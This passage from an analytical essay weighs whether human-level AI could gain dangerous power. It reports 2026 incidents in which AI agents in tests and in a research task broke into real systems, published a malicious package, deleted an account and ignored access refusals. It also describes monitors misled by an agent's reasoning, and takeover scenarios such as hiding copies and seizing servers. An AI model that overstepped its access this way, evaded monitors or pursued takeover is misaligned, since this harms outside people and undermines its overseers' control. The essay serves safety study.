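Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent climate control system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels and decides to get rid of all the people. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that a very intelligent machine could not have such poor judgement. She argued that the parts of human intelligence, including emotions, desires and a sense of self, can't easily be separated. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals along with its other abilities by being embedded in human society. Common sense, values and social judgement would temper its pursuit of those goals, and she thought general intelligence could not exist without them. She admitted that she couldn't prove that intelligence is inseparable from its apparent human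 shortcomings, and she expected that building such machines would take many decades, if not centuries.

This argument is hard to reconcile with Kelly's. If abilities are separable, as Kelly thinks, a machine can be superb at hacking and have terrible judgement. If they are not, a machine that improves greatly at one thing will tend to improve at the rest. That is close to the ladder of intelligence Kelly rejects, and it weakens any argument that relies on machines having permanent gaps in ability.

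A sceptic can hold both views by applying them to different machines. Perhaps a machine can have single skills without common sense, but not the full range of human skills. A person can learn to lay bricks without understanding clients, but can't run a building firm without understanding them. Narrow machines would then be harmless because they can do too little, and general ones because they have common sense. Mitchell's more recent essay in The Yale Review fits this reading. She describes current AI as uneven and says that language models, unlike most people, have no deep concern for the consequences of their actions. On her 2019 view, such systems are not yet generally intelligent.

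This leaves out the machines in between. The combined position is reassuring only if common sense has to appear by the time a machine's abilities are broad enough to cause severe harm. Otherwise, some machines will be capable of severe harm and lack common sense. Mitchell gives no reason to think that common sense comes first. Premise 4 would supply one if severe harm required excelling at nearly everything, but the evidence on hacking counts against that.

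Common sense also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A con artist needs excellent social judgement to know what the victim will believe. Mitchell's argument therefore holds only if a general machine cares about what people want as well as understanding it.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

AI systems got into several real organisations' computers in 2026, which allows a test of these ideas. In September Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents involving its Claude models. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake let the models reach the real internet. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

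Claude Mythos 5 read a document saying that employees of its fictional target would install a certain Python package. The package didn't exist, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python users get their software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number, failed, and then found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

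Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The model downloaded users' email addresses, read private data and deleted an account.

The other two models had lost contact with their targets. An unreleased research model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet and broke into a real company's system, but stopped when it recognised the company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally cut itself off from its target, tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

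The hacking was mostly basic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models in the first three cases exploited problems such as weak passwords rather than complex flaws. The models were persistent, working for between 10 and 34 hours per run, and good at finding ways around obstacles. The harm was limited, as Bundy would have predicted, but partly by luck. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies that routinely check new software. If ordinary businesses had installed it, the same lapse in judgement could have done much more damage.

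### Whether the models could tell

The models may have carried on because they could not recognise the real internet, which would be a gap in ability, or because they could recognise it but were inclined to continue anyway, which would be a propensity. Greater capability alone might close a gap in ability, but a bad propensity could persist as the model's skills grew.

In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, since the models had been told they were offline and arguably had good reason to believe it. In September, the company withdrew much of that account and instead blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

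Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions, so it rarely used its ability to recognize real systems. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the model's bias against seeing the evidence as real, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model was working on something else and had been told that it was offline.

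A second experiment is harder to explain as an honest mistake. The researchers went back to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, added evidence that the internet was real, and let the model continue. It acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in about 45%, as often as before. Only a flat statement that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

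Opus 4.7 needed a different kind of reminder, to check whether it had permission. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model had already recognized this. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of runs in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. When asked whether it had permission, the model answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had given it permission, it answered every time that it had none.

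Reminders to stay within the exercise also became less effective as Mythos 5 took more steps. It stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three steps since the reminder. A short test would probably miss this weakness in judgement.

ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* gives a more innocent explanation, blaming much of the behaviour on small operational mistakes and impossible tasks that pushed the agents to cheat. Some of Anthropic's results support it. When researchers gave the research model a working way to quit without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had also shown clear signs of wanting to quit. But faulty set-ups can't explain everything. In a separate British government test, the testers had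 given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the testers counted 19 attempted actions against outsiders, including the creation of fake identities. They weren't sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

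The evidence points mostly to propensity, at least for Mythos 5, and later models strengthen the case. In a simulation of its incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while the more capable Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. Anthropic also found that extra training on tasks where the right response is to accept failure reduced biased reasoning. It had left early versions of that training out of Mythos 5, partly because staff found the model more usable without them, and now calls this a mistake.

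Developers can therefore change a model's judgement without a matching change in its skill. This supports Kelly's view that abilities are separable and counts against relying on Mitchell's view for current systems. Mitchell could reply that none of these models is generally intelligent, but they were still able to break into real companies.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's best-known incident in Australia happened during an ordinary research task. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), an OpenAI agent was researching public healthcare costs when it got into non-public areas of a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (2026) dates the incident to June.

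The agent was good at finding a way in but often failed to recognise, or respect, a refusal. The harm was small. OpenAI said the agent had seen combined statistics and the names of internal files, but no patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which OpenAI did not confirm in its published account. The government closed the portal and moved the data.

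ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the behaviour misaligned and compared the agent to someone who climbs a fence, though not a particularly high one, without being asked to. Novaknown takes a milder view, pointing out that the site existed to give anyone health data and that the politicians' language went further than the established facts.

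Marles's account suggests a propensity, because he says the agent broke in after the site had denied it information. But software often refuses requests because of a technical fault, and an agent might mistake a ban for another fault to work around. Telling a propensity from such a mistake would take experiments like Anthropic's, in which researchers replay the run with a clearer prohibition.

The incident also shows that small harms can go unnoticed for a long time, during which nobody can stop the agent from repeating its misjudgement. OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, and Australian security agencies had not detected the breach. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two which the company rated "critical" had taken months to come to light.

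### Why unfamiliar ability profiles are hard to test

Most exams and job interviews can leave some skills untested because people who have the tested skills nearly always have the others too. In a driving test, which takes less than an hour, the examiner watches the candidate park, turn and merge, but never checks whether he would follow a navigation system into a lake. The test works because people who can park, turn and merge nearly always know not to do that.

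Testers can't assume that a machine with one skill also has the related skills a person would have, which is why Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against judging a strange intelligence by a few tests. In her Yale Review essay, Mitchell gives an example from 2018 of a program that was very accurate at recognising skin cancer in photographs. It turned out to rely partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had often put one beside the dangerous growths. A dermatologist with the same score would almost certainly have relied on the skin itself. Mitchell recommends the methods of psychologists who study babies and animals. They change one detail at a time to find out what a correct response depends on.

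Finding a failure through testing is slow when the failure depends on several conditions at once. Anthropic had tested its models extensively before release, but never on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. If testers listed 20 conditions that might matter, they would have 1,140 combinations of three to test, and some failures appear only after a model has worked for hours.

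Judgement is especially hard to test because a safe test has to be a simulation. In Anthropic's reconstructions, the models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the situation was in some way fake. Harmful behaviour in a test might therefore mean that a model was reckless or that it had recognised the test. Good behaviour is also ambiguous, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

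Watching models at work avoids that problem, but a model's written reasoning can mislead the monitor. Anthropic ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through one of its monitoring systems, which uses another AI model to look for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it concluded from the written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

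## From individual intelligence to power

Breaking into a poorly defended company takes skill but not much power, whereas taking over a country takes a lot of both. Premise 4 allows for a machine that is dangerous because it is very good at gaining power. Sceptics reply that intelligence brings people little power, so a machine as intelligent as people would gain little too. In May 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defended much of this argument but drew a less reassuring conclusion from it.

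### Intelligence and authority

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recounts telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. By the same definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel conceded that he had more or less defined intelligence as power. One could instead define it as skill at abstract reasoning, but the most powerful people are not the best at that. Patel suspects that extreme power may be even less related to abstract reasoning than to height. That may go too far, since Swedish chief executives and politicians scored well above average on cognitive tests.

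Patel thinks power comes mainly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and it gives him authority as president. Patel considers games such as Go and Diplomacy misleading because their designers made strategic reasoning decisive. Companies are making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, but he doubts that skill at those tasks has much to do with power. He accepts that a digital mind could have all of Trump's skills and drives.

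The argument about Stalin treats what people achieve as a measure of what they are able to achieve. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 100, Ann would achieve 90 as president and 10 as an unknown clerk, while Ben would achieve 95 and 40. Ben would do better than Ann in either job, but if Ann is president and Ben is the clerk, she achieves 90 and he achieves 40. A definition that considered many starting positions would rank Ben higher, and it wouldn't make Stalin a genius merely because he ruled the Soviet Union. The example still supports Patel's main point, because moving Ann from clerk to president adds 80 points, far more than the 5 or 30 points that separate her from Ben in the same job.

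Patel contrasts Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, with Britain, which had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel cites Garett Jones, who has written that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals but strongly correlated with how well whole countries do. Patel attributes this to smarter societies cooperating more and saving more, but there are other explanations. Prosperity pays for schooling and nutrition that raise test scores, and averaging over millions of people cancels out much of the luck that separates one person's income from another's. Whatever the explanation, organised groups can clearly do things that none of their members could do alone. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, without any single AI outthinking everybody.

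This supports the sceptics' view that one human-level mind would gain little power by itself. But a successful firm doesn't need any employee who excels at nearly everything, or at gaining power, so a firm made up of AIs could become very powerful even if none of them met either condition in premise 4.

### Objections, and a change of mind

One reader asked Patel whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, intelligence matters for power, even though charisma, ambition and appetite for risk matter too. Another thought the right comparison was between people and lions. People differ fairly little in intelligence, so other factors determine who leads, but a much larger difference might outweigh those factors. This is a good objection to using world leaders as evidence about superintelligence, but a weak one against sceptics about human-level AI, because a machine that matched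 people would not be that far ahead of them.

A third reader argued that capability and power go together more closely in AI than in people. The institutions that make AI smarter are also deploying it in business, media and government. A model that is brilliant at programming soon has customers, whereas an equally brilliant person can remain unknown.

The longest reply to the copy of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum starts from the unevenness in ability that sceptics emphasise. People have different talents, so a complicated project needs several people, and power goes to whoever is best placed to direct them. An AI trained on the right data might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and thousands of copies could work towards the same goals. The commenter shows that this combination of talents is possible, but not that current training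 produces it.

In November 2026 Patel announced that he had changed his mind, mainly about timing. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AIs to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because recent progress in mathematics has been fast and AI research resembles the well-defined problems that AI already solves. Neither reason implies that AIs will gain authority or trust more easily. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that could solve famous open problems but couldn't edit his videos.

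The new timetable affects one part of the May argument. The best experts in every field include the best negotiators, fundraisers and campaign managers. If Patel is now right, the gap between technical skill and skill at gaining power will close within a few years, and the only obstacle left will be the need for authority and trust. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, doubts that this need would protect people. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it. However, he was describing a superintelligence, which might not face some of the obstacles that a machine that only matched people would.

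### Why people don't take over the world

Alex Altair's *How dangerous is human-level AI?* (2022) examines those obstacles by asking why no person has ever taken over the world. Many have wanted to, and whatever stopped them might also stop a machine. Altair imagines software that understands the world and makes plans about as well as a person does, but need not share any human values.

| Obstacle | How it stops people | Whether it would stop a human-level machine |
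|---|---|---|
| Motive | Most people don't want to rule everyone else | Only if its goals rule this out |
| Effort | Constant ambition is exhausting | Probably not |
| Risk | Failure can mean prison or death | Often, but it depends on the machine's goals |
| Skill and resources | Even very ambitious people seldom get beyond running a company or a country | Yes |
| Fragility | Anyone can die in a car accident | Yes, until it can copy itself |
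| Rivals | Others seize the same opportunities and combine against anyone who gets too far ahead | Yes, especially if others have similar machines |
| Cooperation | People of similar strength do better by sharing than by fighting | Unclear |

Altair gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can make 100,000 before its engineers shut it down at the end of the year. Whether it settles for that depends partly on how many it could make by taking over the world. Suppose a successful takeover would yield 100 billion paperclips and a failed attempt none. The attempt would then be worth making at any chance of success above one in a million. A machine that valued each extra paperclip less than the last, as most people do with money, would need much better odds.

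A human-level machine is easier to destroy than a person at first, because its files can be deleted, but it becomes harder to destroy once there are copies that nobody knows about. Even then, it would need people to keep the electricity on and replace broken hard drives. Altair points out that if it killed everyone, it wouldn't survive for long unless it had first worked out how to do those jobs itself, without anyone noticing.

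Rivals would be a serious obstacle. A machine could start an online business as easily as anyone else, but there is no particular reason to expect it to earn more than average. Starting resources also matter for a long time, because wealth tends to produce more wealth. Someone who starts with $1,000 and earns 20% a year takes about 52 years to overtake someone who starts with $1 million and earns 5%.

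Cooperation might work less well between people and a machine than among people. A machine that proposed a truce would reveal that it had considered attacking, which would give people a strong reason to switch it off. Neither side could easily check that the other would keep its word. Altair concludes that a human-level machine could be more or less dangerous than an individual person, and that a small change in its circumstances could decide whether it escaped. Such a machine would also think of taking over the world long before it had a realistic chance of succeeding, which might give its developers time to notice.

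One commenter doubted that even Putin could repeat his own rise, suggesting that he might come out on top only once in a hundred simulations of his life from the age of 30. The commenter then imagined a lone machine facing a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping it, and suggested that if people built a thousand such machines, one might get through. Each machine would pass every obstacle with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a thousand independent attempts would produce at least one success about 4% of the time, which is still a large risk when the loss would be everything.

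Another commenter agreed with Patel that human power comes almost entirely from other people. Rulers usually take over an existing organisation, and no post of world dictator exists. The commenter thought human-level AI could change this even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. A ruler with enough of it would no longer depend on soldiers and officials, who are expensive, slow to train and sometimes disloyal.

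### Many copies of one mind

David Udell's *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* considers a colony of "ems", human minds running as software. They would all have the same values, so they might cooperate extremely well, and they could run fast and in large numbers. Udell guesses that roughly human-level AIs in the same position could kill everyone before becoming superintelligent, if they could take over their servers and find enough computing power.

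A commenter objected that a huge number of fast, perfectly coordinated minds would no longer be human-level AI. They would be equivalent to all of humanity put together, which is "literally a superintelligence". The commenter added that the first human-level AI might run fifty times slower than a person. Another commenter expected the first such systems to have different strengths from people, and perhaps to be much less inclined to pursue long-term plans. AI training may not reward gaining power over others the way human evolution did.

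The first commenter is right that the group would exceed human level, but each copy could still only match a person. Developers produce a file, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run as many copies as they like. Showing that one copy is harmless therefore doesn't show that the file is. The sceptics conclude that human-level intelligence doesn't imply dangerous capability. That could be true of a single copy even if the system a company operates is very dangerous.

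Copying also removes the need to train each new worker. Secret weapons programmes struggled partly because know-how had to pass from person to person in the laboratory. A copy of a model starts with everything the original learned in training, though it lacks what other copies have since discovered unless someone passes that on.

High speed and large numbers help in different ways. A thousand copies of an AI can search a thousand filing cabinets at once, but they can't divide up a negotiation in the same way, because each step depends on the one before. A single copy running a thousand times faster could do its part of either job sooner, though in the negotiation it would still have to wait for the other side to reply. If the first human-level AIs were fifty times slower than people, as the commenter suggested they might be, 50 million copies would do only as much thinking as a million people,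 and they would be too slow to handle an emergency.

Another advantage would be loyalty. One of the replies to Altair observes that anyone raising an army has to stop soldiers from stealing supplies, defecting or overthrowing their commander. An army of loyal robots would not have this problem, and a company with equally loyal workers would not lose them to competitors. But copies with the same character don't always have the same interests. Two copies of a selfish person would each want the money for themselves, and two copies of a model might negotiate against each other for different clients. Copies would cooperate most easily if they all wanted the same outcome, regardless of which of them brought it about.

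AISafety.info, a website that introduces people to AI risk, answers sceptics who think success depends more on determination or courage than on intelligence. It argues that developers could train those traits too, and that an AI could work day and night without losing motivation. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks machines can't have such traits. The website also predicts that advanced AIs will coordinate perfectly, but the evidence so far suggests that AIs coordinate less well than that.

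### A thousand agents and one theorem

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its AI model Claude, working mostly on its own, took 11 days to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

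The project took dozens of agents, all running the same model. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that a researcher also directed the work, and that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. A platform called Prove2Me solved the problem. It kept a shared map of which statements still needed a proof and how each one depended on others. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and each proof had its own file, so agents didn't overwrite one another's work.

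Martin and colleagues then tried again without the platform or the researcher. They gave 1,000 agents, running a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof, and 47 lemmas (smaller results) from the earlier version. One agent was the lead and the rest were helpers. The agents shared a database where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. Apart from the sketch and these roles, they got no guidance on how to prove the theorem or organise themselves. The agents finished in 28.7 hours, and their proof was one-seventh as long as the first.

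These results show that human-level performance by one agent doesn't limit what a group can do. They also show that identical minds don't automatically work well together, since the early teams failed until they had a good way to share information. It's harder to say how much the extra agents helped, because the second team, which was about nine times faster than the first, also had a better model and a head start from the 47 lemmas.

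A proof is also unusually easy for a team to build. It divides into pieces, and Lean rejects any piece that is wrong, so one agent's mistake can't go unnoticed and ruin the others' work. People planning a coup have no such way to check each step, and they might learn that they misjudged a general only when he reports them to the police.

### How many copies the computers could run

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that human-level AIs could threaten civilisation through sheer numbers. He counts an AI as human-level if it can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. This is a demanding standard, since some leading scientists and software engineers work this way.

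His estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. If training takes C arithmetic operations, and one copy working at human speed takes r operations a second, the computing that went into training could run copies for C/r seconds in total. Karnofsky takes C to be 10³⁰ and r to be 10¹⁴, based on a forecast for about 2036. That gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The answer changes in proportion to either assumption:

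| Operations used in training | Operations per second for each copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | About 300 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | About 30 million |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | About 300,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁵ | About 30,000 |

More recently, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, based on the expected size of computer clusters in about 2027. Each copy would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies could do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, although Amodei notes that they might have to wait for the physical world or for slower software.

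Current prices give a lower figure for what a customer could buy. The second Fermat team wrote about 2 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces, or 2 million per agent at about 19 a second. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so the whole team's output would cost about $80,000, or $2.80 an hour for each agent. At that rate, running one agent nonstop for a year would cost about $24,000. A billion dollars would pay for about 41,000 such agents, which would work as many hours as about 180,000 full-time employees.

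This leaves out the charge for everything the agents read, which could add a lot, but a company that runs its own model pays only for the computing. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would cost more than $7 trillion a year at the same rate, so a rich company could buy the working hours of a very large corporation today, but not those of a large country. Current agents also fail at most freelance projects, so they are not yet the remote workers he had in mind.

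The number of copies also depends on who owns the computers. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. This concentration makes it easier to know where most copies are running, but it also means that a mistake at one company or a decision by its leaders could affect a very large number of them.

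### Shared blind spots

A thousand human advisers will disagree, and some will notice what others missed, but a thousand copies of one model may all miss the same thing. Suppose a model gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and a team of copies decides by majority vote. If the copies' errors were independent, adding copies would quickly remove almost all of the team's errors. But if every copy gets the same 10% of questions wrong, and only the remaining errors are independent, the team will still get that 10% wrong however many copies vote.

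| Copies voting | Wrong decisions if all errors are independent | Wrong decisions if half of each copy's errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11% |
| 101 | Fewer than one in a billion | 10% |

In the second case, adding copies can never get the error rate below 10%. A similar limit applies when a team averages its estimates. If any two copies' errors have correlation r, the average of n copies is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. When r is 0.5, averaging a million copies is about as accurate as averaging two independent ones.

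The break-ins during Anthropic's tests suggest that shared errors are a problem. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in most simulations of its incident, so a committee of copies that had all followed the same steps would usually have voted to go ahead. Copies that hadn't taken those steps recognised most of the evidence as real. Some errors therefore depend on what a copy has been doing, and a team could reduce them by consulting a copy that hasn't been involved. Errors can also spread between models, as happened when the AI monitor relied on Mythos 5's reasoning.

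For a group of AIs attempting a takeover, shared blind spots are a weakness. People who found a trick that fooled one copy could use it on all of them, as amateurs did with the Go programs. This strengthens the weakest-link reply, because adding copies doesn't help against an obstacle that stops every copy. But shared errors are also a danger to people who rely on AI. If a thousand companies used the same model as a manager, they might all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas only a few would make it if they had hired different people.

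### Experiments take time

Kelly argues in his essay at The Technium that no amount of intelligence would bring immediate progress. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds progress back. Nobody can find out how cells age by reading everything ever written about them and reflecting on it. Someone has to do experiments, which can't go faster than the cells grow. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help pick out promising ideas, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out, so someone still has to test the results.

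Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with six spent on analysis and planning and four on waiting for cells and patients. Even if AI did all the thinking instantly, development would still take four years. More copies of the AI wouldn't shorten that unless they found a way to run the trials in parallel or to manage with fewer. Kelly accepts that AI will considerably speed up discovery, partly by asking questions no person would ask.

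The charge of thinkism is a good objection to stories in which a machine invents a new weapon overnight and builds it the next morning. It's weaker against harms that don't require new science. A hacker can test an exploit within minutes, and a persuasive chatbot can influence people just by talking to them. AI research experiments run on computers, so they take computing power and time but don't involve waiting for cells to grow. Kelly is probably right that making machines smarter will also take a lot of trial and error, but a company with thousands of agents can do much of it at once.

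### Whether people can withhold power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think the discussion should be about power from the start. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and attribute human power to tools and knowledge, since modern brains differ little from those of our distant ancestors. They accept that AI capabilities may increase indefinitely, but deny that this must give AI systems enough power to cause a catastrophe. In their view, people can limit what a system has access to, monitor what it does, keep its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs like those on stock exchanges.

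They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly. One tool for predicting sepsis, for example, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Electric power took about forty years to raise productivity noticeably, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. AI outperformed professional fundraisers in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard this doesn't refute the prediction. People in those experiments gave away at most £1, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already said of a similar test that giving a £20 bonus to charity was too small a sacrifice to count. It is still unknown whether AI could persuade a guard to open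 a locked door or an engineer to hand over a password.

Withholding access from an AI system limits what it can do only if the system can't take that access itself. The AI agents that broke into the Medicare portal and several companies' computers in 2026 did so without anyone having to trust them, though they did little with their access. Karnofsky expects a hostile group of AIs to get around people's control in similar ways. The AIs might take over servers while appearing to work normally, or pay human allies to rent computers for them. People would then need to know which machines to switch off. He offers these as examples of what might happen, and each would take several steps that people could interrupt.

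Karnofsky also considers whether rival companies and governments would keep one another's AIs in check. He thinks they would not if AIs everywhere shared goals that conflicted with people's and were willing to cooperate, because the outcome would then depend on the strength of all AIs compared with that of all people. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people have AI too, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it. So a lot depends on whether the AI systems that people use to defend themselves would stay on their side. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about how well AIs that vastly outnumbered people would treat them, and about how much weight to give the fact that current models mostly seem nice.

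People may also choose to give AI power. A company whose competitors let AI agents sign contracts and manage staff will be under pressure to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that badly controlled AI is bad for business. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, the firm with the strongest reputation for safety, did well and more careless firms dropped out. They admit that markets have often failed to keep products safe until governments stepped in, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. A human-level machine could most easily be given great power in the military, because a government that feared its rivals might give it control of weapons.
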